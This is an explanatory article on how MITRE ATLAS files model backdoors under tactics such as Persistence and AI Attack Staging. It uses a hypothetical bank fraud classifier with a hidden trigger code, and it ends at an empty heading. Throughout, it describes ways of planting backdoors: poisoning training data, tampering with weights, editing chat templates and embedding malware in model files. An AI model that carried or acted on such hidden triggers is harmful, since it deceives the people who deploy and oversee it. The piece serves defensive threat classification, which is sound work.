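# Where MITRE ATLAS places model backdoors among adversary tactics

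## Backdoors, and how a catalogue of adversary tactics works

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of ways adversaries attack AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of intrusions into computer networks. Both catalogues group attacks by the adversary's goal at a given step, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. One attack in ATLAS is planting a backdoor in a machine-learning model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition holds. Academic researchers classified this attack differently from MITRE.

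### What a backdoor is

Suppose a bank screens payments with a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, here "fraudulent" and "legitimate". An attacker makes the classifier pass any payment whose reference field contains the code QX-4471, regardless of the amount or destination. It handles all other payments as well as before. The code is the trigger, the input pattern or condition that activates a backdoor.

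The bank's ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor. A data scientist checking the classifier would run it on a sample of past payments and count its mistakes. Because none of those payments carries the code, the count would be about the same with or without the backdoor.

Planting the backdoor and triggering it are separate acts. The attacker plants it once, which requires some influence over the model or what goes into it. Triggering it only requires submitting a payment, which any customer can do, and the attacker can repeat this as often as they like. Months may pass between the two acts. The person who planted the backdoor may also sell the code to people who have never had inside access to the bank's systems.

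An attacker can make the change in three places. One is the training data. Data poisoning means changing training data or labels so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. In the bank's case, the attacker adds fraudulent payments to the records, each carrying the code and labelled legitimate. When the bank next trains its classifier, it learns to treat the code as a strong sign of a legitimate payment. The bank's own engineers thus create the backdoor, using software nobody has tampered with. Poisoning doesn't always produce a backdoor, though. For example, mislabelling payments at random just makes the classifier worse.

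Another place is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model classifies a payment. Weight tampering means changing these in a trained model, either directly or by further training, without altering the victim's training data. The attacker needs write access to the bank's stored model, or must get the bank to adopt a model that already contains the change, for instance by publishing it on a site where developers share models. An auditor who checked the bank's payment records would therefore find nothing wrong with them.

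The last place is the rest of the model artifact, the file or package in which developers store and share a model. Besides weights, it can hold the architecture (the description of the model's layers and how they connect), code, templates and settings. The bank's package might include a short script that tidies up each payment before the classifier sees it. An attacker could add a line that replaces the real amount with a trivial one whenever a payment contains the code. The backdoor would work even though the training data and the weights were clean. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) uses "AI artifacts" more broadly, for the software that trains and runs models, the data for training and testing them, and their configurations and parameters.

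### Tactics, techniques and sub-techniques

MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 as part of FMX, a research project that used a live part of MITRE's own corporate network as a laboratory. One team imitated known intruders, another tried to detect them, and both worked from the same list of what intruders do. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018), a paper on the catalogue's design, that the project assumed the intruder was already inside. MITRE published ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. It has since grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October.

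A tactic is the adversary's goal at a given step, and a technique is the means they use to reach it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK describes these as the "why" and the "how". Persistence, for example, is the tactic of keeping a foothold in the victim's system through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. One technique for it is Pre-OS Boot, in which the adversary's code starts before the operating system does and so survives a restart. A sub-technique is a more specific description of a technique. The paper by Strom and colleagues lists three for Pre-OS Boot, including Bootkit.

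A technique can belong to several tactics, because an adversary can use it for different purposes. Strom and colleagues describe tactics as "tags" that MITRE attaches to a technique according to the results it can achieve. Scheduled Task/Job, in which an intruder has the computer's scheduler run a program, is tagged with Persistence because the scheduler will start the program again after a restart. It is also tagged with Privilege Escalation, the tactic of gaining higher-level permissions, because some schedulers run programs with more rights than the intruder has. Only some of its sub-techniques can be used for privilege escalation. MITRE requires each sub-technique to have a single parent, but not to carry all of that parent's tags.

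An entry in the catalogue has two tags when MITRE sees two results an adversary could be after. The tags do not show which of the two a particular intruder wanted, so an analyst has to look at the intrusion to find out.

### From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to ATLAS

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with eleven other organisations including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and the University of Toronto, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, from which ATLAS grew. In a survey Microsoft ran beforehand, 25 of 28 businesses reported that they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that the matrix copied ATT&CK's structure because it was meant for security analysts, who already knew that structure and would not have to learn another. Microsoft and MITRE initially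 filled the matrix with attacks they had checked against machine-learning systems in production. They had also found that attackers combined methods specific to machine learning with ordinary ones such as phishing.

The matrix also shared a contributor with ATT&CK. Blake Strom, first author of the ATT&CK design paper, is listed among Microsoft's contributors in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), the matrix's introductory page.

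Academic researchers had by then been publishing attacks on machine learning for well over a decade. In an interview that MITRE published about the matrix, Mikel Rodriguez, who directed its work on AI and autonomy, praised this research for studying specific vulnerabilities. He thought analysts also needed to see how the vulnerabilities interact in an attack, and to have a common vocabulary for them. This partly explains why researchers and analysts later sorted backdoors differently. A researcher who studies one vulnerability can take the rest of the attack as given, whereas an analyst has to place it in a chain of steps, most of which may have nothing to do with machine learning.

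MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021. The first release had 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE (2021) imported from ATT&CK. MITRE dates the present entries for Privilege Escalation and Credential Access to October 2023, Command and Control to April 2024 and Lateral Movement to October 2025. The September 2025 release had 15 tactics, and Lateral Movement brought the total back to 16. In the July 2026 release, 14 tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, were written by MITRE for AI systems. The ATT&CK design paper had expected that other technologies might need their own tactics. This history matters for backdoors because MITRE files the manipulation of a model under both Persistence, which it took from network security, and AI Attack Staging, which it wrote for AI.

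Outside organisations still supply much of the content. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for a phase of work that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and focused largely on AI agents and large language models. They also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so any description of it needs a date.

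### The sixteen tactics

The July 2026 release puts the tactics in the following order. MITRE defines each by what the adversary is trying to do.

1. Reconnaissance: gathering information about the victim's AI systems and research in order to plan.
2. Resource Development: creating, buying or stealing what the operation will need, such as infrastructure, accounts and AI artifacts.
3. Initial Access: getting into the system that contains or uses the AI.
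4. AI Model Access: reaching the model itself, perhaps through a public interface for queries, through a product built on the model, or through the physical place where its data originate.
5. Execution: running malicious code hidden in AI artifacts or software.
6. Persistence: keeping a foothold by way of AI artifacts or software.
7. Privilege Escalation: gaining higher-level permissions.
8. Defense Evasion: avoiding detection, including by security software that itself uses AI.
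9. Credential Access: stealing account names and passwords.
10. Discovery: learning how the victim's AI environment is laid out.
11. Lateral Movement: moving on to other systems in that environment, such as model registries and training pipelines.
12. Collection: gathering AI artifacts and related information to steal or to use later.
13. AI Attack Staging: preparing the attack on the target model, for instance by training a stand-in model, poisoning the target or crafting data to feed it.
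14. Command and Control: communicating with compromised systems in order to direct them.
15. Exfiltration: getting stolen data out.
16. Impact: manipulating, interrupting or destroying AI systems and data, or eroding confidence in them.

MITRE does not always update the tactic names that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK in both at the same time. In April 2026 it split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Three months later ATLAS still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic.

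The columns run roughly from preparation to damage, but an attack need not follow that order. In its FAQ, MITRE describes the ATT&CK tactics as "unordered" and notes that a single intrusion may not include all of them, since an adversary's goals change along the way. ATLAS has no equally plain statement, but its definitions lead to the same conclusion. AI Attack Staging stands thirteenth, after nearly everything an intruder might do inside a network, yet its definition allows some of its techniques to be carried out offline, so adversaries could use them before touching the victim's network. Adversaries may also use AI Model Access, in fourth place, at any point from staging the attack to its final impact. An attacker who altered the bank's classifier before the bank downloaded it would have started well to the right of the first column. A tactic's position in the matrix is therefore poor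 evidence of when an attacker plants a backdoor.

### Maturity labels and case studies

In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity label to the techniques in ATLAS, which records how much evidence there is for their use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list three labels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, where friendly specialists play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
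- Realized: a real adversary has used it in a real incident.

A paper reporting that a university group had planted the QX-4471 backdoor in its own classifier would support the label Feasible. A red team using the backdoor to get past the bank's live screening would support Demonstrated, and thieves using it to move money would support Realized. The labels describe the evidence for an attack, not how common or harmful it is, and one incident is enough for Realized.

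A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, but its sub-technique Datasets is only Demonstrated. A technique has only one label, even if it falls under two tactics. So when an entry under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging is marked Realized, the label doesn't show which of the two purposes attackers have used it for, or whether they have used it for both.

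Case studies are better evidence on that point because each describes one attack step by step and assigns the steps to tactics and techniques. ATLAS divides them into Incidents, which are attacks by real adversaries, and Exercises, which are attacks by researchers or red teams. MITRE (2023) mentions an Incident involving a facial-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million. An Exercise can establish that a backdoor would serve a certain tactic, but it is weak evidence that criminals or spies want to use one that way, because the testers choose the goal themselves.

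Suppose the bank finds the code and asks two specialists what kind of attack it has suffered. An analyst who works with ATLAS would ask what the attacker was trying to achieve. Altering the classifier to keep a way back into the bank's systems belongs under Persistence, while altering it to prepare for a later fraud belongs under AI Attack Staging. An academic researcher would more likely ask when the flaw entered the model. If it came in with the training data, the researcher would call it a training-time attack, the academic class for attacks made while a model is being trained. The two specialists could therefore agree on every fact of the case and still give the bank different answers.

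## The ATLAS entries on backdoors and the tactics they sit under

ATLAS has no single entry for backdoors. An analyst recording the attack on the bank's classifier would have to combine entries on publishing a poisoned file, getting it into the victim's systems, altering the model and triggering the alteration. These entries fall under six of the sixteen ATLAS tactics.

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a data file. In the file, each technique has a description, a maturity label and a list of platforms. A separate part near the end links techniques to tactics through relationships of the type "achieves". For instance, T0020 (Training Data Poisoning) achieves TA0006 (Persistence). The placements below come from the July 2026 release, numbered 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026).

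Software as well as people will read these links. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre that MITRE runs with companies, plans an ATLAS AI Agent that will draw on a knowledge graph of the catalogue. A doubtful link could therefore end up in such tools' answers.

### Placements in the July 2026 release

The table follows the matrix's column order and omits the "AML." prefix from MITRE's IDs. Platforms are the kinds of system a technique applies to. Predictive AI covers models that classify or forecast, like the bank's. Generative AI covers models that produce text or images, agentic AI covers models that use tools to act on their own, and Enterprise means ordinary IT systems.

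| ID | Name | Tactic | Maturity | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0115 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Resource Development | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0115.000 | Datasets | Resource Development | Demonstrated | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0115.001 | Models | Resource Development | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0010 | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Initial Access | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
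| T0010.002 | Data | Initial Access | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0010.003 | Model | Initial Access | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0011.000 | Unsafe AI Artifacts | Execution | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic, Enterprise |
| T0020 | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0018 | Manipulate AI Model | Persistence; AI Attack Staging | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
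| T0018.000 | Poison AI Model | Persistence; AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0018.001 | Modify AI Model Architecture | Persistence; AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0018.002 | Embed Malware | Persistence; AI Attack Staging | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0018.003 | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Persistence; AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | Generative, agentic |
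| T0043.004 | Insert Backdoor Trigger | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | Predictive |
| T0031 | Erode AI Model Integrity | Impact | Realized | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| T0059 | Erode Dataset Integrity | Impact | Demonstrated | Predictive, generative, agentic |

ATLAS lists Manipulate AI Model under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging, but of these two tactics it lists Training Data Poisoning only under Persistence. These placements match MITRE's wording. Its description of Persistence gives "poisoned training data or manipulated AI models" as examples of what adversaries leave behind, while its description of AI Attack Staging mentions poisoning the target model but not poisoning data.

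### The steps of one attack

Suppose the attacker cannot reach the bank's own records, so they build a set of payments poisoned with the code QX-4471 and upload it to a dataset-sharing site. This step falls under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, in the Resource Development tactic. The entry covers both new artifacts and malicious variants of legitimate ones.

The attacker could also poison a dataset that someone else publishes. Many large datasets only list the web addresses of their items. MITRE's Domains entry, also in Resource Development, describes how an adversary can buy expired addresses and replace the original items with poisoned examples.

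Next, the bank's engineers download the dataset and add it to their records. MITRE lists this step under AI Supply Chain Compromise, an Initial Access technique that covers adversaries who get into a system through its AI hardware, data, software or models. Its Data sub-technique also covers an adversary who changes labels while an outside labelling service is producing them. MITRE adds that the attacker will sometimes need "secondary access" to complete the attack, and most backdoors do require it. The bank's attacker gains nothing from the poisoned payments until they can submit a payment of their own.

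The bank then trains its classifier. Training Data Poisoning, under Persistence, covers adding, removing or changing samples, altering labels, and manipulating the processes that collect data and feedback. MITRE says it can cause targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, worse performance, and backdoors that specific inputs activate. MITRE also notes that the behaviour may persist after the poisoned data is gone. If the bank deleted the downloaded dataset a week after training, its classifier would still pass payments with the code.

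An attacker who works on the finished model would come under Manipulate AI Model. Its description includes what amounts to a definition of a backdoor. A manipulated artifact may behave as expected under ordinary conditions and become malicious only "for selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". There are four sub-techniques:

- Poison AI Model: changing the weights, whether directly, by training the model on poisoned data, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset), or by interfering with its training in some other way.
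- Modify AI Model Architecture: adding or removing layers, or adding operations before or after the model. An adversary can insert a separate network that changes the model's behaviour depending on the input, which MITRE describes as "effectively creating a backdoor".
- Embed Malware: putting malicious code into the model file. Some formats can run code when somebody opens the file. One is pickle, which Python programmers use to save objects.
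- Modify Prompt Construction Logic: changing the templates and settings that determine what text a language model receives.

The script that cleans up the bank's payment data before it reaches the classifier fits best under Modify AI Model Architecture, because that entry includes pre-processing operations. The fit isn't perfect, since the attacker wouldn't change the model's layers.

If the bank downloads a whole model instead of a dataset, the Execution tactic also applies. Under that tactic, Unsafe AI Artifacts covers artifacts that cause harm when a victim loads them or uses them for inference (running the trained model on new inputs). The adversary doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because a model package can use intended features of its software, such as a template that alters the model's outputs. This is broader than the tactic's own definition, which is getting adversary-controlled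 code to run. A chat template is arguably code, since it is usually a small program, but it is less clear whether a configuration value that changes a model's behaviour counts.

Before stealing a large sum, the attacker may try a small payment to see whether the code works. MITRE calls this Verify Attack, and it calls putting the code into the reference field Insert Backdoor Trigger. Both are under AI Attack Staging, so MITRE classes both as preparation for the attack. The closest entry for the classifier's wrong decision is Evade AI Model, which MITRE links to Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. The stolen money comes under Financial Harm, an Impact entry.

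The two Impact entries in the table are a poor fit for this attack. Erode AI Model Integrity means degrading a model's performance with adversarial inputs until its owner loses confidence in it. Erode Dataset Integrity means poisoning data to make it less useful and waste the time of whoever has to correct it. Both attacks succeed when the victim notices that something is wrong, but the thief needs the bank to keep trusting its classifier. The entries still belong in the table because they show that MITRE also classifies data poisoning by the damage it does. For example, randomly mislabelling the bank's payments would fit both Erode Dataset Integrity and Training Data Poisoning.

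### Training on poisoned data has two entries

Poisoning data to plant a backdoor fits two techniques that MITRE lists under different sets of tactics. Training Data Poisoning (T0020) is only under Persistence, while Poison AI Model (T0018.000), which includes training a model on poisoned data, is under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging. One analyst could record the attack on the bank as T0020 and another as T0018.000, so a count of attacks by tactic would depend on whose record it used.

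T0020 and T0018.000 could be distinguished by who trains the model. T0020 would cover an adversary who alters the data and leaves the victim to train on them, and T0018.000 would cover an adversary who trains the model and hands it over. Weight tampering, as distinct from data poisoning, means roughly the second.

But MITRE doesn't draw this line, and parts of the text count against it. Poison AI Model (T0018.000) also includes "otherwise interfering with its training process", which fairly describes adding bad records to someone else's training data. MITRE also says that adversaries use Insert Backdoor Trigger together with Poison AI Model, and doesn't mention Training Data Poisoning there. If Poison AI Model covered only models the adversary had trained, the Insert Backdoor Trigger entry would name no accompanying technique for backdoors planted through training data, the route most familiar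 from academic work.

Poison AI Model also covers changes that aren't backdoors. MITRE describes changes limited to certain categories, topics, concepts or facts, as well as general loss of performance, without using the word "backdoor" or mentioning a trigger. Making a classifier misjudge every payment from one country would qualify, although the attacker would need no trigger. The condition that makes a change a backdoor appears in the description of its parent technique, Manipulate AI Model.

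Weight tampering also appears in LLM Jailbreak, the entry on getting a large language model to ignore its safety rules. Most of that entry is about prompts, but it also covers editing or fine-tuning the weights to produce an "uncensored" model. MITRE links the technique to Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. A model that never refuses isn't backdoored, because it has no trigger. But a chatbot that an attacker fine-tuned to drop its safety rules only when a prompt contained a secret phrase would be both jailbroken and poisoned, so the same change to the weights could go under any of four tactics.

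### Sub-techniques and their neighbours

ATLAS lists all four ways of manipulating a model under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging. They seem to share these tactics because their parent technique has them, not because MITRE judged each one separately. Every sub-technique in the July file has exactly the same tactics as its parent, although the rules of ATT&CK do not require this.

The shared tags, Persistence and AI Attack Staging, make the least sense for the sub-technique Embed Malware. MITRE writes that the malware may allow adversaries to achieve Execution, achieve Command and Control, and exfiltrate data, but its description mentions neither of the tagged tactics. Persistence is defensible, because malware in a model file can certainly help an intruder stay in a system. AI Attack Staging is harder to defend when the malware only opens a connection to the attacker's computer and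 the attacker has no interest in the model itself. The shared tags are therefore better evidence of how MITRE sees model manipulation in general than of how it sees any one method.

The other entries under the two tactics give some idea of what MITRE means by each. AI Attack Staging has six techniques:

- Create Proxy AI Model, in which the adversary builds a stand-in for the target.
- Manipulate AI Model.
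- Verify Attack.
- Craft Adversarial Data, to which Insert Backdoor Trigger belongs.
- Generate Deepfakes.
- Generate Malicious Commands.

Manipulate AI Model is the only one of these entries that changes a model the victim will go on using, and the only one listed under a second tactic. The others cover making something to use in an attack or checking that it works.

The Persistence tactic has nine techniques. The two oldest, Manipulate AI Model and Training Data Poisoning, date from May 2021. MITRE has added the other seven since March 2025, and they mostly concern content that an AI system will read again later. In RAG Poisoning, for example, the adversary plants documents in a database that a language model searches before answering. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, which MITRE introduced in September 2025, the adversary corrupts an agent's memory or conversation thread. Others involve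 the agent's configuration and tools. None of these seven requires the adversary to change the model's weights.

ATLAS lists backdoors under Persistence, alongside attacks that a defender could often undo by deleting a document or resetting an agent's memory. But a backdoor in the weights is not a separate item that a defender can delete.

### Planting and triggering on different platforms

MITRE lists predictive, generative and agentic AI as platforms for Poison AI Model and Training Data Poisoning, but only predictive AI for Insert Backdoor Trigger. Taken literally, these listings include techniques for planting a backdoor in a language model but no matching technique for triggering it.

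An attacker might fine-tune a coding assistant to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Planting this backdoor falls under Poison AI Model, but typing the phrase is harder to classify. LLM Prompt Injection, under Execution, covers prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its instructions. The phrase would have no such effect on an unaltered model, so recording it as a prompt injection would send defenders looking for a malicious instruction in the text when the fault is in the weights.

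ATLAS has an entry called Triggered, a sub-technique of LLM Prompt Injection that applies only to agentic AI. It covers malicious prompts that take effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's environment. The hidden element is the prompt, and the model itself may be sound.

The description of Insert Backdoor Trigger also dates from an earlier conception of the attack. MITRE describes a "perceptual trigger" that an adversary adds to inference data and that people may be unable to notice. This fits a sticker on a road sign or a faint pattern in a photograph. It fits less well with the bank's code, which is plain text in a field that anybody can read, and with the "contexts, or deployment conditions" that MITRE now includes under Manipulate AI Model. A backdoor could become active on a certain date, or when the model runs inside a certain company, without the adversary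 having to insert anything.

The gap may only mean that MITRE hasn't yet updated the trigger entry. Platform labels that separate kinds of AI are fairly recent. In a copy of ATLAS that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, stored in November 2024, the platform for the technique Journals and Conference Proceedings is simply "ATLAS". MITRE rewrote Manipulate AI Model and Training Data Poisoning on 31 July 2026, but last changed the trigger entry on 27 May. The trigger's label may also follow that of its parent, Craft Adversarial Data, which MITRE lists as applying to predictive AI only. I would be cautious about taking the label as a judgement that language models have no triggers.

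### What the maturity labels establish

MITRE labels Manipulate AI Model as Realized, but among its sub-techniques only Embed Malware has that label. Poison AI Model, Modify AI Model Architecture and Modify Prompt Construction Logic have the lower label Demonstrated. The parent's label probably rests on malicious code in model files, which needs no trigger and can leave the model's predictions unchanged. The label therefore doesn't prove that criminals or spies have poisoned a model's weights.

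Training Data Poisoning (T0020) is also labelled Realized, while Poison AI Model (T0018.000) is labelled Demonstrated. Both labels can be right, even though a real adversary who poisons training data that someone then uses to train a model has also poisoned a model in the sense of T0018.000. T0020 covers manipulated feedback, biased behaviour and general loss of performance, so a single incident of any of these would be enough for the Realized label without anyone having planted a backdoor.

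The remaining Realized labels in the table could have a similar explanation. Publishing a poisoned model includes publishing one with malicious code in it. Compromised data and compromised models in the supply chain can both contain what MITRE calls "traditional malware". Every Realized label in the table could therefore be accurate even if there is no recorded case of a real adversary planting a trigger-activated backdoor in a model's weights. Someone may still have done it, since a successful backdoor is hard to notice and MITRE can only label what somebody has found and reported.

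### Revisions from 2020 to 2026

MITRE and its partners have changed where they place backdoors among the tactics since the framework began. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of October 2020 listed "Pre-Trained ML Model with Backdoor" under Initial Access, treating the backdoored model as a way into the victim's system. Its closest successor is "Model", a sub-technique of "AI Supply Chain Compromise", which is still under Initial Access. MITRE created the entries for model manipulation, data poisoning and the backdoor trigger in May 2021, shortly before it launched the ATLAS website.

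By 2024, T0018 was called Backdoor ML Model and was already listed under both Persistence and ML Attack Staging, the earlier name for AI Attack Staging. Its two sub-techniques were Poison ML Model and Inject Payload, which meant adding code to the model file that detects the trigger and overrides the model's output. Poison Training Data (T0020) was under Resource Development and Persistence, and Publish Poisoned Datasets (T0019) was under Resource Development.

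In 2025 MITRE replaced "ML" with "AI" throughout the catalogue and renamed Backdoor ML Model to Manipulate AI Model. The change probably came in the April release. A copy of ATLAS kept by MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, has entries from March 2025 but still uses the old "ML" names. MITRE dates its revision of both tactics, and the creation of Embed Malware, to 9 April. By June the new name was in Trend Micro's Japanese guide *MITRE ATLASとは何か* ("What is MITRE ATLAS?", 2025). In July 2026 one "ML" remained, in the definition of Persistence, which referred to "modified ML artifacts".

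The new name broadened T0018, which had been named for backdoors, to also cover models that someone had simply made worse and files that installed malware. Trend Micro summarised the technique as changing a model's behaviour or embedding malicious code through the weights, the architecture or malware that runs when the model loads. This summary doesn't mention a trigger, although the one for Poison Training Data does. MITRE restored some of the older meaning in July 2026, when it added the sentence about selected inputs, contexts and deployment conditions.

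MITRE also reused the number T0018.001, formerly Inject Payload, for Modify AI Model Architecture and kept the entry's creation date of May 2021. A 2024 threat report that cites T0018.001 therefore refers to a payload in the model file, but a reader who looks up the number today would find a description of added layers and operations.

The July 2026 release made the largest changes since then. MITRE had listed T0020 under both Resource Development and Persistence in May, but in July it kept only Persistence. It also withdrew T0019 and T0058, the entries for publishing poisoned datasets and poisoned models, and replaced them with Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, T0115. The new technique has a sub-technique for agent tools, which previously had their own entry. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, dates that entry to February 2026.

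The two changes seem to belong together. An adversary who prepares poisoned data and offers it to the public is developing a resource, which T0115 now covers, so T0020 is left for the effect on the victim's model. This division is cleaner than the one in May, but it leaves a small gap. If an attacker poisons a dataset privately, intending to pass it to the bank through a contractor, the preparation no longer has an obvious entry in Resource Development because nothing was published. Handing the data over would come under AI Supply Chain Compromise.

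MITRE seems to have changed T0020's name from Poison Training Data to Training Data Poisoning at the same time. Entries revised on 31 July use the new name, while the sub-technique Data, last revised in May, still uses the old one. The July description of T0020 mentions backdoors that specific inputs activate, but it no longer refers readers to Insert Backdoor Trigger for how an adversary would later activate the hidden flaw. The trigger entry refers only to Poison AI Model, so neither description now connects data poisoning directly with triggers.

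The other addition in July was Modify Prompt Construction Logic, T0018.003. Before a language model reads a user's message, software wraps it in a template that marks who is speaking and may add standing instructions. Developers often distribute this template with the model. For example, GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on one's own computer, can hold the template and the weights in one file. An attacker can edit the template so that it adds an instruction, which the user doesn't see, whenever a message contains a chosen phrase. MITRE also lists changes to the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads) and to the format in which a model calls its tools.

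This is a backdoor by the ordinary definition, since the behaviour is hidden and depends on a condition. The attacker needs no training data and leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing them with the originals would not reveal the backdoor. MITRE placed the entry under Persistence and AI Attack Staging, like its siblings, and also expanded Unsafe AI Artifacts, which falls under Execution, to cover such templates. An edited template can therefore count as Persistence, AI Attack Staging or Execution, depending on the entry used.

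## The case for filing backdoors under persistence and attack staging

MITRE's placement of backdoors follows from its definitions of the two tactics. MITRE describes Persistence as maintaining a foothold "via AI artifacts or software" and lists poisoned training data and manipulated models among the things adversaries leave behind. In AI Attack Staging, adversaries use their knowledge of and access to the target system to tailor an attack, and MITRE gives poisoning the target model as an example.

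The filing follows from these definitions. It is harder to judge whether the definitions are sensible, since MITRE could have written them differently. In ATT&CK, MITRE summarises Persistence as trying to maintain a foothold. MITRE added the reference to AI artifacts for ATLAS.

MITRE doesn't explain in its definitions why it files backdoors under persistence and attack staging. Cunningham and Dotter say MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces, but this doesn't explain the choice of tactics. MITRE may have discussed the choice elsewhere, such as in a talk or the project's repository. The argument below is therefore an inference from the definitions and from ATT&CK's published rules.

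### The argument

Suppose the thief who targets the bank steals an engineer's password instead of uploading a poisoned dataset. Each step of the intrusion has its own immediate goal. The thief logs in, looks around the network and finds the server that stores the classifier. The bank can change the password at any time, so the thief downloads the classifier, trains it further until it passes any payment carrying the code QX-4471, and saves the altered version over the original.

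Two weeks later the bank discovers the theft, changes the password and restarts its servers. MITRE's definition of Persistence includes both changed credentials and restarts as interruptions, but neither affects the backdoor. The server loads the same altered weights after the restart, and the thief can still get a fraudulent payment through without logging in. This is the basic case for Persistence, because the intruder has lost the original way in but kept something useful inside the bank's systems.

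Poisoned training data could let a backdoor survive retraining. If the thief had added poisoned payments to the bank's records, the bank might notice something wrong with the classifier and replace it, but a new one trained on the same records would probably learn the backdoor too. Deleting the poisoned records wouldn't repair a model already trained on them, so an intruder who altered both the records and the model would force the bank to find and fix both. This may be why MITRE gives data and models as separate examples of what adversaries leave behind.

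The case for AI Attack Staging is simpler, because altering the classifier is preparation for the fraud and earns the thief nothing until they submit a payment with the code. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, copied from ATLAS into D3FEND (MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods), similarly describes the trigger as activating the embedded vulnerability "at a later time".

One alteration can therefore serve two goals. A thief who has already planned a fraud would plant a backdoor mainly to prepare for it. A spy might plant the same backdoor in case they lose access, and never use it.

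The most doubtful step in this argument is treating the power to get a payment approved as a foothold, because the code doesn't let the thief read the bank's files or run commands on its computers. An altered classifier doesn't provide access if "access" means a way into the network.

ATLAS leaves room for a broader meaning of "access". MITRE describes Initial Access in ATT&CK as trying to get into the victim's network, but in ATLAS as trying to gain access to "the AI system". ATLAS's AI Model Access tactic also includes indirect access through a product built on the model. On this reading, the thief keeps access to part of the system because they can still control some of its decisions. A later section covers the evidence on how long that control lasts, particularly once the victim retrains the model.

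### Rules from ATT&CK

ATLAS borrowed more than tactic names from ATT&CK. MITRE intended the ATT&CK design paper by Strom and colleagues partly as a guide to building similar catalogues for other technologies. The paper was last revised in March 2020, seven months before ATLAS's predecessor appeared, so it doesn't mention ATLAS, but its rules are fairly easy to apply to backdoors.

The most important rule is that the adversary's goal determines the tactic, even when the action is the same. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files. If an intruder does it to avoid detection, it is classed as File Deletion under Defense Evasion, but if the aim is to deprive the victim of the files, it is classed as Data Destruction under Impact.

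MITRE gave backdoors a single entry under two tactics, rather than splitting them in the same way into one entry for altering a model to keep access and another for altering it to prepare an attack. It had also used one entry with two tactics in ATT&CK for process injection, in which an intruder runs malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running. Process injection hides the code from some security tools and may also give it the program's permissions, so Strom and colleagues put it under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Altering a model is closer to process injection than to deleting files, because the bank's altered classifier both outlasts the stolen password and makes the later fraud possible, whichever of these the thief had in mind.

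When MITRE considers a new behaviour for ATT&CK, it asks whether recorded use supports the proposed tactic or, if there is no data, whether related techniques make that use plausible. ATLAS can therefore list model manipulation under Persistence if the comparison with other persistence techniques is convincing, even without a recorded case of an intruder planting a backdoor in a model's weights to keep access.

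However, the paper's SQL injection example supports the opposite view. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a poorly secured web form and the database runs them. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting code may lead to persistence, credential theft and several other results. But they treat SQL injection only as a way of gaining access, because that is how adversaries are known to use it and there is little data on other uses. A sceptic could likewise argue that a backdoor's possible later benefit isn't enough to justify filing it under a tactic.

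SQL injection produces persistence only if the attacker then does something else, such as installing a program, whereas an altered model itself stays behind. This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection, but it doesn't show that any intruder has altered a model to keep access. Strom and colleagues thought that a catalogue for a field where few adversaries operate, or where nobody reports what they do, might need to include a significant amount of theoretical behaviour or behaviour from red teams. They considered such a catalogue useful but did not regard it as an ATT&CK model.

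Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*, an Italian trade article on the April 2026 release, reports that MITRE split Defense Evasion because hiding from defences and breaking them are different behaviours. The article describes the replacement tactics as focusing on the adversary's intentions instead of the technical result. Classifying a backdoor by its possible results, as the design paper does, always puts it under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging, but classifying it by the adversary's intentions may put it under only one of them in a given case.

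### Similar techniques in ATT&CK

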